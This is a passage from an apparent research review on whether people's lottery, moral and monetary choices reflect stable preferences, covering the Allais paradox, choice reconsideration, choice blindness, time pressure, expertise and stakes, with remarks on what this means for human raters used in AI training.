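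This combination violates Savage's "sure-thing principle". In each choice, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever option she takes, so they should not affect her decision. On the other eleven tickets, the two choices are identical. Savage himself broke the principle when Allais tested him, but on reflection he changed his answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original choices were reasonable. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, stresses that Allais meant his example as an argument about how a rational person chooses, not as a record of the mistakes real people make.

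### Rules that people pick for themselves

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people react as Savage did. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first decided, for each of six rules of consistent choice, whether to have it applied on their behalf or to choose for themselves. They then made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Whenever a participant's choices conflicted with a rule she had picked, the researchers showed her the conflict. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Any of these decisions could determine her pay.

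One of the rules says that adding an option a person doesn't want should not change which of the others she prefers. Suppose a black lottery gives a 20% chance of $10, a grey one a 40% chance of $6, and a white one a 20% chance of $7. A participant breaks the rule if she picks black from all three but grey when offered only black and grey. White is a worse version of black, so adding it gives her no reason to change her mind, though it may make black look better by comparison.

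Between 82% and 90% of participants picked each rule, but those who picked a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not picked it, and the difference could be due to chance. Depending on the rule, between 24% and 85% of the people who picked it broke it at least once. These rates are a poor guide to everyday choices, because Nielsen and Rehbeck deliberately used questions that had led people into mistakes in earlier studies.

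Participants faced 468 conflicts. They changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of them, dropped the rule in 13%, and changed neither in 37%. So when people resolved a conflict, they usually did what Savage had done. But the results varied a lot by rule. For the rule about unwanted options, people changed their choices in 78% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 2%. They were less sure about the independence rule, a close relative of Savage's principle. It says that if a person prefers one lottery to another, she should still prefer it when there is some fixed chance she will get a third lottery instead. For this rule, they changed their choices in 34% of conflicts, dropped the rule in 16%, and changed neither in 47%.

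Leaving a conflict unresolved doesn't show that people stood by their choices. Some participants were probably tired. In a version of the experiment that produced more conflicts, participants left 33% of them unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. Others may not have understood the problem, since people left more conflicts unresolved when the rule involved mixing lotteries together.

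### Reconsidering retirement investments

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) used larger but hypothetical stakes. They asked 596 Cornell students to choose between investment plans that would determine how much they could spend each year in retirement. The students faced the same underlying choice several times, presented in different ways. For example, one screen might show a plan as a 50% chance followed by another 50% chance, and another might show it as a single 25% chance. Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, about a quarter of the choices on this pair of screens were initially inconsistent.

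The researchers then put a student's two answers on one screen and asked whether it made sense for them to be the same or different. If she said they should be the same, she could choose which answer to keep. Students who had made circular choices, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, could rank the options or decline to.

By the end of the second session, the returning students' inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible. Circular choices fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. One kind of inconsistency did not fall. Some students chose differently between a safe and a risky investment at age 50 depending on whether they had also had to turn down a safe investment at 35. This happened 13.9% of the time at the start and 14.2% at the end. Benjamin and colleagues found that turning down the earlier investment made some students more cautious and about as many bolder, which their model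 of regret-like behaviour could not explain.

In the researchers' statistical model, average risk aversion did not change systematically, but the random variation around it fell by roughly 70%. If the model is right, the students' first choices were mostly noisy reports of the preferences they ended up with. This matches the harmless kind of haste in the drift-diffusion model, where collecting more answers makes up for less careful ones. But the estimate assumes that people's real preferences obey the rules, so it treats every deviation as error. Simpler counts of the students' choices showed a small shift towards risk. Benjamin and colleagues think both results can be true, because these students were so tolerant of risk that random slips mostly made them look more cautious than they were.

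### People who hear the argument and keep their choice

Other researchers have found people much less willing to follow Savage. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem and then showed each person an argument against the choices they had just made. Afterwards, the most common pattern was still to break Savage's principle. In a second experiment, which Benjamin and colleagues review, people read arguments for both sides before choosing. They rated the argument against the principle as more convincing, but most then chose in line with the principle.

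The 1974 experiment was small and used imaginary money. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) describes two modern retests by Humphrey and Kruse, who also found that people often kept their original choices. In the first, which involved 147 people and real money, about 41% broke the principle at the start and about 41% broke it after reading a short argument against their own choices, but many of them were different people. Of the 60 who had first broken the principle, 32 now followed it, and of the 87 who had first followed it, 33 now broke it. In total, 44% of participants switched sides, which is hard to reconcile with either Savage's view that people who break the principle are making a mistake or Allais's view that they are expressing a firm preference.

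Breaking the principle in the direction opposite to Allais's example has no well-known defence, and most people who had done so changed their choices to comply after reading Savage's argument. This suggests that people correct a choice more readily when they can't see a good reason for it.

Herweg and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design had favoured the rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck had mixed sensible rules with absurd ones, which may have made the sensible ones look better. They had also shown people conflicts between a rule and their choices only if they had picked the rule. Their analysis therefore left out people who rejected a rule and knowingly broke it, who are the clearest examples of people standing by their choices.

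In the new experiment, 237 people in Bonn considered four sensible rules, made lottery choices for real money, and then reviewed all their decisions, whether or not they conflicted. The lotteries were shown in a way that let people see what they might miss by following a rule. Fewer people picked the rules this time, with support ranging from 83% for never taking a plainly worse lottery to 40% for a rule much like Savage's principle.

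The researchers called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and intentional if she ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Of the violations they could classify, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. When they counted only people who had picked the rule at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule. Much of the disagreement between the two studies therefore comes from which people they counted.

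"Intentional" may be too strong a word for some of these cases. Participants could change a decision only by clicking through to a separate screen. If a participant had turned down a rule at the start and then broken it, the researchers classified her as an intentional violator even if she did nothing more. In about seven in ten of the intentional cases, the person's view of the rule never changed, and some of these people may have left their decisions alone just because they wanted to finish.

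### Does showing people a conflict pressure them to conform?

A participant who sees her answers next to a rule may guess that the experimenter wants them to match. Benjamin and colleagues admit that their wording may have hinted at this, because they told students they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another.

Nielsen and Rehbeck tested for such pressure with the absurd rules that Herweg and colleagues later removed. Each absurd rule reversed a sensible one. An example is "if you prefer A to B and B to C, then you prefer C to A". If people were only being obedient, they should have changed their choices to fit these rules too. In the laboratory, only 11% of participants on average picked each reversed rule, and those who broke one they had picked were more likely to drop it than to change their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck then repeated the test online with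 500 people, using only the independence rule and its reverse. The table gives the share of conflicts that ended each way, leaving out the few per cent that ended in other changes.

| Conflict with | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Changed neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sensible rules, laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Their reverses, laboratory | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence rule, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
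| Its reverse, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The laboratory results suggest that obedience explains only part of the effect. Online, people changed their choices to fit a senseless rule just as often as to fit the real one, so their revisions are poor evidence of what they value, at least for independence. Online participants who scored lower on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to change their choices to fit the independence rule than to drop it, while higher scorers did each about equally often. One participant wrote that the choices that conflicted with the rule had been the hardest, and that they had switched them all to fit it. This person seems to have used the rule to settle a question on which they had no firm view.

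The online participants are the most relevant to AI training, because many paid raters also work online, unsupervised and with reason to finish quickly. If a developer showed such raters a written principle and asked them to reconsider, the developer would learn little from the share who changed their answers without also testing a principle that nobody should accept.

Benjamin and colleagues used a different control. About half of the pairs they asked students to reconsider were already consistent, and students changed only 1.9% of these, compared with 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs. This shows that students didn't change their answers just because they were asked to reconsider. They may still have felt pressure to be consistent, since that would have given them no reason to change pairs that already matched.

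Benjamin and colleagues review evidence that is more useful here, from experiments in which people faced the same choices again with no mention of a rule. The participants' choices generally became more consistent, but plenty of inconsistency remained. Benjamin and colleagues treat this as a plausible lower bound on how far people would accept the rules after thinking more thoroughly.

Presenting the same options more clearly can also expose a mistake. In one choice used by Herweg and colleagues, both lotteries gave a 20% chance of €30, but one gave a 42% chance of €9 and the other only 38%, which made the second plainly worse. In the main experiment, participants had to work this out from ranges of ticket numbers, and 52% of them took a worse lottery at least once. When 112 other people saw a simple list of prizes and chances, none of them did. Nobody had told them about a conflict or changed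 the stakes, so poor presentation is the likely cause of most of these choices. Teaching people to spot a worse lottery may not work as well. In *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025) found that people kept choosing such lotteries after training.

### Spotting mistakes without asking people to revise

Researchers could avoid the problem of pressure if they had another way to tell a mistake from a preference. They often use the common-ratio effect, a relative of Allais's example, as a test case. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, although the second pair is just the first with both chances divided by four.

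Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues showed that random noise cannot explain this pattern, so it is systematic, but it could still be a bias. *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, a 2022 reanalysis of 39 articles, found that the effect's frequency depends on the experiment's design, including how researchers present the lotteries. This gives some support to each side, since people may be misreading one format or may care about something that only one format brings out.

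*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) used experiments with more than 4,000 people to compare three ways of settling such questions. The first is to check whether people misunderstood the options. The second is to ask how confident they are in their choice. The third is to see whether they show the same pattern in a similar task without risk, where a right answer exists and the pattern is clearly an error.

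The methods disagreed about whether the common-ratio effect was an error. Comparison with the riskless task suggested that it was, but checking for misunderstandings did not. Judging by confidence, the people who chose badly were those who did not show the effect. Each method also had problems. The check for misunderstandings missed many bad choices in the riskless task, where the researchers knew the right answer. The similarity between the tasks mostly disappeared once people understood that one of them involved no risk.

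People often had low confidence for reasons other than thinking they had chosen badly. Some were unsure how the lottery would turn out, some found the options almost equally good, and some were unsure what they ought to care about. A developer who asks raters how confident they are and discards the unsure answers would discard all of these along with the real mistakes.

### Answers with nothing stable behind them

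Reconsideration can correct a mistake only if the person has a view to return to. The earliest strong evidence that people often have no such view came from Converse's survey data, in which the same Americans answered questions on political issues in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

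On the clearest issue, whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, people's answers four years apart differed no more than their answers two years apart. If people had gradually changed their minds, the four-year difference should have been larger. Converse concluded that a small group held firm views on the issue and that everyone else answered more or less at random.

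The political scientist Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions would produce the same pattern even in people whose views never changed, because each person would read the question a little differently each time. Later work gave him considerable support. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues showed that averaging a person's answers to many questions on the same topic gives a much more stable score. An answer that changes may therefore be a non-attitude or a noisy report of a real attitude, and researchers need several related questions to tell which.

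Averaging does not help when two ways of asking lead people to opposite answers. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this in 1971 with pairs of bets. One bet was nearly safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two pay almost the same on average. Many people chose the safe bet, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they named a higher price for the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. The researchers found the same pattern with real money in a Las Vegas casino.

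A common explanation is that people pay more attention to the size of the prize when they price a bet, and more to the chance of winning when they choose between bets. Neither method is obviously the right way to measure what they prefer. A rater could similarly prefer one AI answer in a direct comparison but give the other a higher score out of ten.

Choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their answer, makes reconsideration a less reliable check on people's choices. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% counting those who later said they had suspected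 something. Many gave reasons that applied only to the face they had rejected. People with unlimited viewing time noticed more swaps than those limited to a few seconds.

Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested moral attitudes in a similar way in 2012. They asked 160 people how far they agreed with 12 statements about moral principles or current issues, then secretly reversed the meaning of two. When participants read their answers back and discussed them, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement. More than half argued for the opposite of what they had first said.

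These people may have had real preferences and trusted the piece of paper in front of them. But if people will defend a choice they never made, defending a choice they did make is weak evidence that they would endorse it on reflection. In a later study by the same group, people who had accepted a swapped face became more likely to choose it when they saw the pair again, so explaining a choice can apparently help to create a preference for it.

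### How much is mistake and how much is unsettled

Benjamin and colleagues asked students why they had changed or kept their choices. Students said they had made an initial mistake in 46% of the changes, that answering the questions had changed what they wanted in 38%, and that the options were equally good in 9%. When they kept conflicting choices, they said 57% of the time that the two situations were different enough to justify different choices, and 25% of the time that the options were equally good.

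Since students resolved 46% of the conflicts they saw, about 21% of all conflicts were mistakes by their own account. About 18% involved a change in what they wanted, another 18% were toss-ups and 31% were deliberate. In the rest, students were confused or unsure, or gave some other reason. Benjamin and colleagues count a change in what students wanted as support for the rules because, they argue, thinking had helped the students understand their own preferences. But the students could just as well have constructed a new preference when they reconsidered.

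Comparing the two sessions provides a check that does not depend on what students said about themselves. Pressure to look consistent could remove contradictions within a session, but it would not by itself lead a student to the same choices a few weeks later. Among students who faced the same sums of money both times, 72.5% of first choices matched across the two sessions. After students had spent much of an hour correcting their choices, 77.7% matched. Reconsidering removed nearly two-thirds of the inconsistencies between differently presented versions of a choice, but less than a fifth of the disagreement between sessions.

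## Laboratory experiments on time pressure, expertise and incentives

The students who corrected their retirement choices may have made their first mistakes through haste, ignorance or lack of interest, and letting them reconsider does not show which. To separate these causes, researchers have to change one condition and hold the others fixed, for example by giving a random half of the participants a deadline. Psychologists and economists have run many such experiments, mostly with moral dilemmas, games played for money and reasoning puzzles.

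### Haste and moral dilemmas

Much of the work on time pressure tests a prediction about the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen. In the switch dilemma, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge dilemma, you can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Psychologists call a verdict utilitarian if it accepts one death to save five, and deontological if it rejects the killing whatever the result. Joshua Greene proposed that a fast emotional reaction produces the deontological verdict and that slower reasoning can override this reaction. If so, people in a hurry should give fewer utilitarian verdicts, especially when they would have to use physical force on the victim.

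Some early results fitted this prediction. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) describes two small experiments by Suter and Hertwig. In the first, 67 people judged dilemmas with or without time pressure. In the second, 80 people were told either to answer as fast as they could or to deliberate carefully. The hurried participants gave more deontological verdicts about direct physical harm, but haste made no difference in the milder dilemmas.

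Tinghög and colleagues then ran a much larger test with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. One group had 35 seconds to read each dilemma and answer. The other group had to wait at least 35 seconds before answering, with no upper limit. Everyone judged the switch and footbridge cases and two others. In one, a hospital watchman can redirect deadly fumes from a room with three patients to a room with one. In the other, people in a sinking lifeboat can save themselves by throwing out an injured passenger who will die anyway. The table shows how often each group gave the utilitarian verdict.

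| Dilemma | 35-second limit | 35-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Fumes | 59% | 55% |
| Lifeboat | 46% | 51% |
| All four | 48.6% | 45.3% |

The overall difference could be due to chance, and Tinghög and colleagues concluded that time pressure does not affect moral judgement in general. But the differences in the switch and footbridge dilemmas are too large to dismiss easily, and both contradict Greene's prediction, because hurried people were more willing to sacrifice the one person. The lifeboat result fits his prediction but is barely clear enough to count as evidence.

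The deadline seems to have changed what some people responded to, in ways that depended on the dilemma. Random guessing would pull every figure towards 50%, so it does not explain this pattern. About 29% of the hurried group would have to guess to raise the footbridge figure from 15% to 25%. That much guessing would also lower the switch figure from 59% to about 56%, but it rose to 66%.

Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, tested a 35-second limit with 1,501 people from an online panel. People under time pressure took 21 seconds on average, compared with 49 seconds for those who had to wait. The scenarios described trades that would benefit someone but that many people find repugnant, such as selling kidneys for transplant. Persson and Tinghög expected hurried people to object more, but people accepted the trade in 33%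 of cases under pressure and 31% after a wait. The difference could be due to chance, and the data make an effect of more than about five percentage points unlikely. Ratings of general statements, such as that some aspects of humanity are sacred, were also practically the same in both groups.

Smaller and more recent studies have not settled the direction of the effect. Del Popolo Cristaldi, Palmiotti and colleagues (2024), in *Pulling the lever in a hurry*, gave 25 students eight seconds to read a proposed action and decide on it, and gave 28 others as long as they wanted. The groups made nearly identical choices, but the study was too small to detect anything but a large difference. Other researchers have used cognitive load, keeping people's minds busy with a second task. Among 311 Swedish students, Tinghög and colleagues found that load reduced utilitarian verdicts in the fumes dilemma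 from 80% to 69% and had no clear effect on the other dilemmas. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* reports instead that load made people more utilitarian in dilemmas that called for an action and made no difference in dilemmas about inaction.

Together, these experiments give little support to the idea that time pressure pushes moral judgements in one general direction, so simply adding a few points to one side would not correct for it.

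### Haste when money is involved

Time pressure has a clearer effect on how people divide money. Before answering the questions about repugnant trades, Persson and Tinghög's participants made six choices about splitting money with a stranger, and any of the six could determine what both people were paid. Each choice was between an equal split of 10 each and an unequal split. Half the participants had seven seconds to make each choice, and the others had to wait seven seconds before choosing.

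One alternative to 10 each was 11 for the participant and 19 for the stranger, which leaves both better off. Under time pressure 62% turned it down, compared with 52% after a wait. When the alternative was 10 and 18, which gives the stranger more without reducing the participant's share, 64% turned it down under pressure and 56% after a wait. Time pressure moved both figures further from 50%, so guessing cannot explain the shift either. Capraro and colleagues had earlier found a similar shift using the same six choices.

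Persson and Tinghög interpret this as a stronger preference for equality. They suggest that people immediately notice and dislike that someone else would get more, whereas working out which option has the larger total takes effort. But a general preference for equality does not explain one of the choices. When the alternative was 12 for the participant and only 4 for the stranger, 70% of hurried people chose the equal split, compared with 77% of those who were not hurried. Hurried people seem to have disliked getting less than the stranger more than they disliked inequality. In an exploratory analysis, most of the shift from efficiency to equality came from women, although a second way of classifying the choices did not clearly confirm this.

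Averaging does not remove this kind of error. A hurried person gives too much weight to the gap between two payments, much as the hurried raters in the earlier worked example gave too much weight to polish. The deadline also added some random noise. Under time pressure, 18% of people made six choices that fitted no consistent set of preferences, compared with 13% after a wait.

In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) studied whether people will pay to punish a cheat. Their 206 participants played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gains 10 cents. If only one does, the other gains 20 cents and the cooperator loses 10. Participants could then spend up to five cents to make their partner lose ten times as much. They thought they were playing against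 people, but the partners were computer programs.

One group had five seconds for each decision, and the other had no limit. The researchers used a statistical model to separate moral punishment, in which someone who has cooperated punishes a partner for cheating, from indiscriminate punishment, a general tendency to punish regardless of what the partner did. Time pressure reduced moral punishment and increased indiscriminate punishment. It also made people who had cheated more likely to punish partners who had cooperated. In a second experiment with 508 people, a 30-second pause for thought before each punishment decision increased moral punishment. All these effects were small, but time pressure in the first experiment only reduced the median time for a punishment decision from 3.5 seconds to 2.4 seconds.

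The largest effect of a deadline comes from a study in which participants gave up nothing by choosing to help. Zhang and Huang (2026), in *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, asked 150 people at a Chinese university whether they would interrupt an important task to help someone in danger. They chose to help in 34% of the scenarios with no time limit, 62% with a three-second limit and 69% with a 1.9-second limit.

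There are reasons to doubt the size of this change from a minority to a majority. Each option was 20 to 30 words long, which is a lot to read in under two seconds. The same key always meant "help", so participants could answer without reading the options. In a second experiment, 120 people judged the same scenarios about friends, acquaintances and strangers, and the same time limits raised help for strangers from 19% to 35%, still a minority. The effect also disappeared when generosity cost money. Tinghög and colleagues let people keep a small sum or give it to a charity, and 44% of decisions favoured the charity under a seven-second limit, compared with 46% after a seven-second wait. Time pressure may make people more willing to say they would help, but no more willing to give money.

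### Fast and slow answers from the same person

Most of these experiments compare one group of people with another, so individual judgements may change even when the average doesn't. Suppose that 50 people out of 100 would approve of some act after thinking about it. Under a deadline, 20 of those 50 reject it and 20 of the other 50 approve of it. The average is still 50%, but 40 people have answered differently than they would have with more time. Researchers can't detect these changes if each participant answers each question only once.

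The two-response design tests whether reflection changes a person's moral judgement by having her answer the same dilemma twice. She first answers against a tight deadline while memorising something difficult, such as a complex visual pattern, which leaves her little capacity for reasoning. She then takes as long as she likes to give a final answer. *The intuitive greater good* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) reports four studies that used this design. *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* (De Neys, 2020) summarises the results. In the vast majority of cases, people whose final verdict was utilitarian had given the same verdict at first, so they had not needed reflection to overcome a contrary instinct.

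Greene concedes in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023) that the dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one. He still maintains, mainly because of studies of people with brain lesions, that separate emotional and rational processes produce the two verdicts.

Bago and De Neys's result suggests that most people who end up with a utilitarian verdict would have given the same verdict in a hurry. It doesn't show how many people start with that verdict and give it up. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, found that quite a few do. They read a version of the switch dilemma to 119 Japanese students, all women, who had five seconds to write down whether they should pull the lever. The students answered again with no time limit, and a third time after about five minutes of discussion in small groups. The number in favour of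 pulling the lever fell from 63 (52.9%) to 52 (43.7%) and then to 44 (37.0%). At least 11 students therefore changed sides when they had more time, and at least eight after the discussion. These are minimums because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

Between their first two answers, the students not only had more time but also filled in a questionnaire that asked how far they agreed with statements such as "I do not want to be responsible for victimizing one person". This could have put the thought into their heads. Agreement with statements of this kind predicted who would refuse to pull the lever, while agreement with statements about dignity and human rights mostly did not. Hashimoto and colleagues think that their participants became more worried about blame and what others would think, and they link this to Japanese culture. They could not test that link because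 they had no participants from elsewhere.

The two kinds of experiment agree about dividing money. Persson and Tinghög describe two studies in which people gave a quick answer and could then change it. In one, people were less tolerant of getting less than the other person when they first answered. In the other, people became more generous on reflection when their generosity would do enough good. So when people have the chance, they move at least partly away from the equal splits they prefer under pressure. These studies come closer to testing reflective endorsement than any comparison between groups does, because they let people revise their own answers.

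The two-response design probably misses some errors, because people tend to defend a choice they have just made. Even people who had to wait before judging a dilemma typically answered in under a minute, so their "slow" answers can't show what they would think after an hour of reading.

### Is the slower answer the better one?

A change made with more time is not necessarily a correction. De Neys calls the general version of this mistake the normative fallacy. Intuition seems less reliable than deliberation when the puzzles are ones in which the obvious answer is wrong, and psychologists built their theories of fast and slow thinking partly on such puzzles. Many readers concluded from this work that intuition produces errors and deliberation produces correct answers.

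De Neys gives a counterexample from arithmetic, in which Beilock and DeCaro asked people whether, for example, (32 − 8) / 4 leaves a remainder. A person can work through the steps, or notice that all the numbers are even and guess that there is no remainder. On tests where this shortcut gave the right answer, people with lower scores for cognitive capacity did better, because those with higher scores tended to do the full calculation and sometimes made mistakes.

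If deliberation can mislead people about remainders, it can presumably also mislead them about values, where there is no answer key to check against. What people think about may matter more than how long they think. In their third experiment, Philippsen and colleagues gave all 527 participants a 30-second pause before they decided whether to punish. They told one group to consider whether punishing would be profitable, and the other to consider whether the partner had behaved fairly. The group thinking about profit punished cheats less. This supports Steiner's point that the conclusions people reach through reflection can depend on how somebody frames the arguments.

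PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 people, in which researchers asked some participants to think about reasons before judging moral dilemmas and others to rely on their intuitions. Thinking about reasons made people pay more attention to moral rules, whereas Greene's original theory predicts more attention to consequences.

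A developer who gives raters more time should therefore expect some of their verdicts to change, but should not assume that every change is an improvement. The case for calling a change an improvement is strongest when there is an independent reason to think the first answer was a mistake. A hurried person who turns down the split of 11 and 19 gives up some of her own money and almost half of what the stranger would have received, only to avoid being behind. Some people will think that is worth it, but when people who chose in haste later change their choice, it is fair to treat the first one as a mistake caused by the deadline.

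### What expertise does and doesn't help with

Expertise can mean knowledge of the facts or skill in moral reasoning. Supplying a fact can change a value judgement. In a survey experiment published in 2001, the political scientist Martin Gilens told some Americans that foreign aid made up less than 1% of the federal budget, and they were less likely than other respondents to want it cut. Many people greatly overestimate how much the United States spends on aid, so the fact could have changed their answers without changing their views about how much a country owes to foreigners.

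People who know the facts can still be swayed by the wording of a question. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked physicians and others to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offers better long-term prospects but carries a risk of dying during or soon after the operation. When the researchers gave the figures as chances of survival, 84% of physicians chose surgery, compared with 50% when they gave the same figures as chances of death. Physicians know that 90% survival and 10% mortality are the same thing, but the wording still affected how they weighed an early death against a longer life.

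In a 2012 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, the order of moral scenarios affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as anyone else's, even though philosophers spend their careers comparing cases and looking for inconsistencies. In this study, the first of two, they gave the scenarios in different orders to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. People who read the footbridge case first, for example, tend to judge the switch case more harshly afterwards. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed at the end, so the effect was not limited to careless judgements about single cases.

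The second study, the 2015 experiment mentioned earlier, tested two obvious objections. One is that the philosophers had answered too quickly, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider different versions of the scenario and different ways of describing it. The other is that most philosophers don't work on these problems, so the researchers also looked separately at participants who said they were experts on those issues or had held a stable opinion before the experiment.

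Neither made a difference. Judgements still depended on the order of the trolley cases and on the wording of a problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people, in which a programme that "saves 200" is the same as one under which "400 die". Philosophers were no less affected than academics from other fields.

Later work is slightly more favourable to experts. In *Intuitive expertise in moral judgments* (2022), Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested specialists in ethics and laypeople for five known biases. The ethicists showed some of the biases but did slightly better than the laypeople in certain cases.

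These studies test only whether irrelevant changes affect a person's answers, and someone can fail that test and still be a good judge in other ways. A trained ethicist may notice a conflict of interest that a layperson would miss, or know an objection that would change the layperson's mind. An order effect isn't always a mistake either. A philosopher who has just condemned pushing the stranger may see a real similarity between that case and the switch case and adjust her view of the latter, although she would then have to explain why she misses the similarity when the cases come in the other order.

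People choose to become philosophers, so these comparisons also mix the effects of training with the effects of whatever draws people to philosophy. Still, if training in moral reasoning made verdicts much more stable, the difference should have appeared in these comparisons. Specialists are a good source of facts, but there is little reason to expect their value judgements to be steadier than other people's. Comparing expert and lay raters of AI answers is a separate matter, because much of that work concerns facts.

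### Paying people for right answers

Economists have long suspected that people make mistakes in experiments because little depends on the result. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* by giving 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong. Some students could earn about $1.30, a normal bonus for such experiments, for a correct answer to one randomly chosen question. Others could earn about $130, slightly more than the median student's monthly income.

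Some of the problems were trick questions. For example, if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, how much is the ball? The answer is 5, but most people think of 10. In other problems, participants had to estimate a probability. If 1% of women screened have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women, a woman with a positive result has about an 8% chance of having cancer. People usually guess far too high. In a third kind, participants had to choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. The researchers gave the probability and card problems in both an abstract form and a more intuitive one. The intuitive probability problems used counts of people instead of percentages, and the intuitive card problems used drinkers and their ages instead of numbers and colours. The table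 gives the approximate share of correct answers.

| Problem | Normal bonus | A month's income |
|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 38% | 48% |
| Probability, abstract | 11% | 8% |
| Probability, intuitive | 25% | 33% |
| Card rule, abstract | 19% | 14% |
| Card rule, intuitive | 59% | 62% |

With the large bonus, students spent about 40% longer on each question, but only their improvement on the trick questions was statistically significant. For the two abstract problems, the data rule out a gain of more than three or four percentage points. The large bonus also did not reduce anchoring, in which an arbitrary number affects an estimate. Students first compared a quantity with a number based partly on the last digit of their phone number. When the comparison number was 10 higher, their estimates were about 5 higher at either level of pay.

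Enke and colleagues think that many of the students were trying hard but did not know how to approach the problem. This explains why the trick questions improved most. On those questions, anyone who doubts their first answer can check it and see that it is wrong, but someone who doesn't know how to combine the cancer rate with the false alarms will not learn how by spending longer on the problem. Across the experiment, an extra minute on a problem was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. The researchers had asked 68 people with a background in experimental economics to predict the results. On average, they expected performance to rise by about a quarter from no bonus to a normal bonus, and by about a quarter again from the normal bonus to the large one.

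This is among the clearest results in the field, because the sample was large, the researchers assigned the two bonuses at random and every problem had a right answer. It suggests that better pay alone would not fix errors of judgement. But Enke and colleagues paid for accuracy and gave people plenty of time, whereas many paid raters earn a fixed sum per comparison and so gain by finishing early. The experiment doesn't show how much accuracy they would lose by doing so. Pay might also improve accuracy more among people who can use the extra time to look something up.

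### When choices have real consequences

Experimenters cannot pay a bonus for correct value judgements, but they can give a choice real consequences for the person making it. If people choose differently when the consequences are real than when they are hypothetical, at least one of their two answers is a poor guide to what they value.

Hypothetical bias is economists' term for the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of it, each of which used the same method to measure both amounts. In the median comparison, the stated amount was 1.35 times the real one. The average was 2.6 times, because a few studies found very large gaps. People who don't have to pay therefore tend to overstate how much they value something, but usually by less than the most famous examples suggest.

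Stakes can also change the preference itself. Enke and colleagues found that higher stakes hardly helped people reason about cancer tests, but they note that in earlier experiments on choices with no right answer, higher stakes often changed behaviour dramatically. In 2002 Charles Holt and Susan Laury found that people became much more cautious with lotteries as the real prizes grew, but not as imaginary prizes did. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People often reject an unfair offer on principle when the sum is small, but behave much more as self-interest would predict when it is large.

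Moral choices show similar gaps between hypothetical and real situations, though the real choices are not always more selfish. They were in *What we say and what we do* (2012), in which Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues let participants keep money by allowing another person to receive painful electric shocks. People who only read a short description and imagined the situation said they would give up most of the money to spare the victim. People who believed the shocks were real kept much more of it. When the researchers added detail to the description, the imagined choices moved closer to the real ones, so part of the error came from picturing the situation badly.

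Dries Bostyn and colleagues staged a trolley problem with live mice (2018, *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*). Each participant saw two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The five mice would supposedly soon receive a painful but harmless shock unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse was shocked, but participants did not know that. About a third of the people who considered the problem on paper said they would not press the button, while only about a sixth of those who faced the cages refused. Participants' answers to the usual written dilemmas did not predict what they did in front of the mice.

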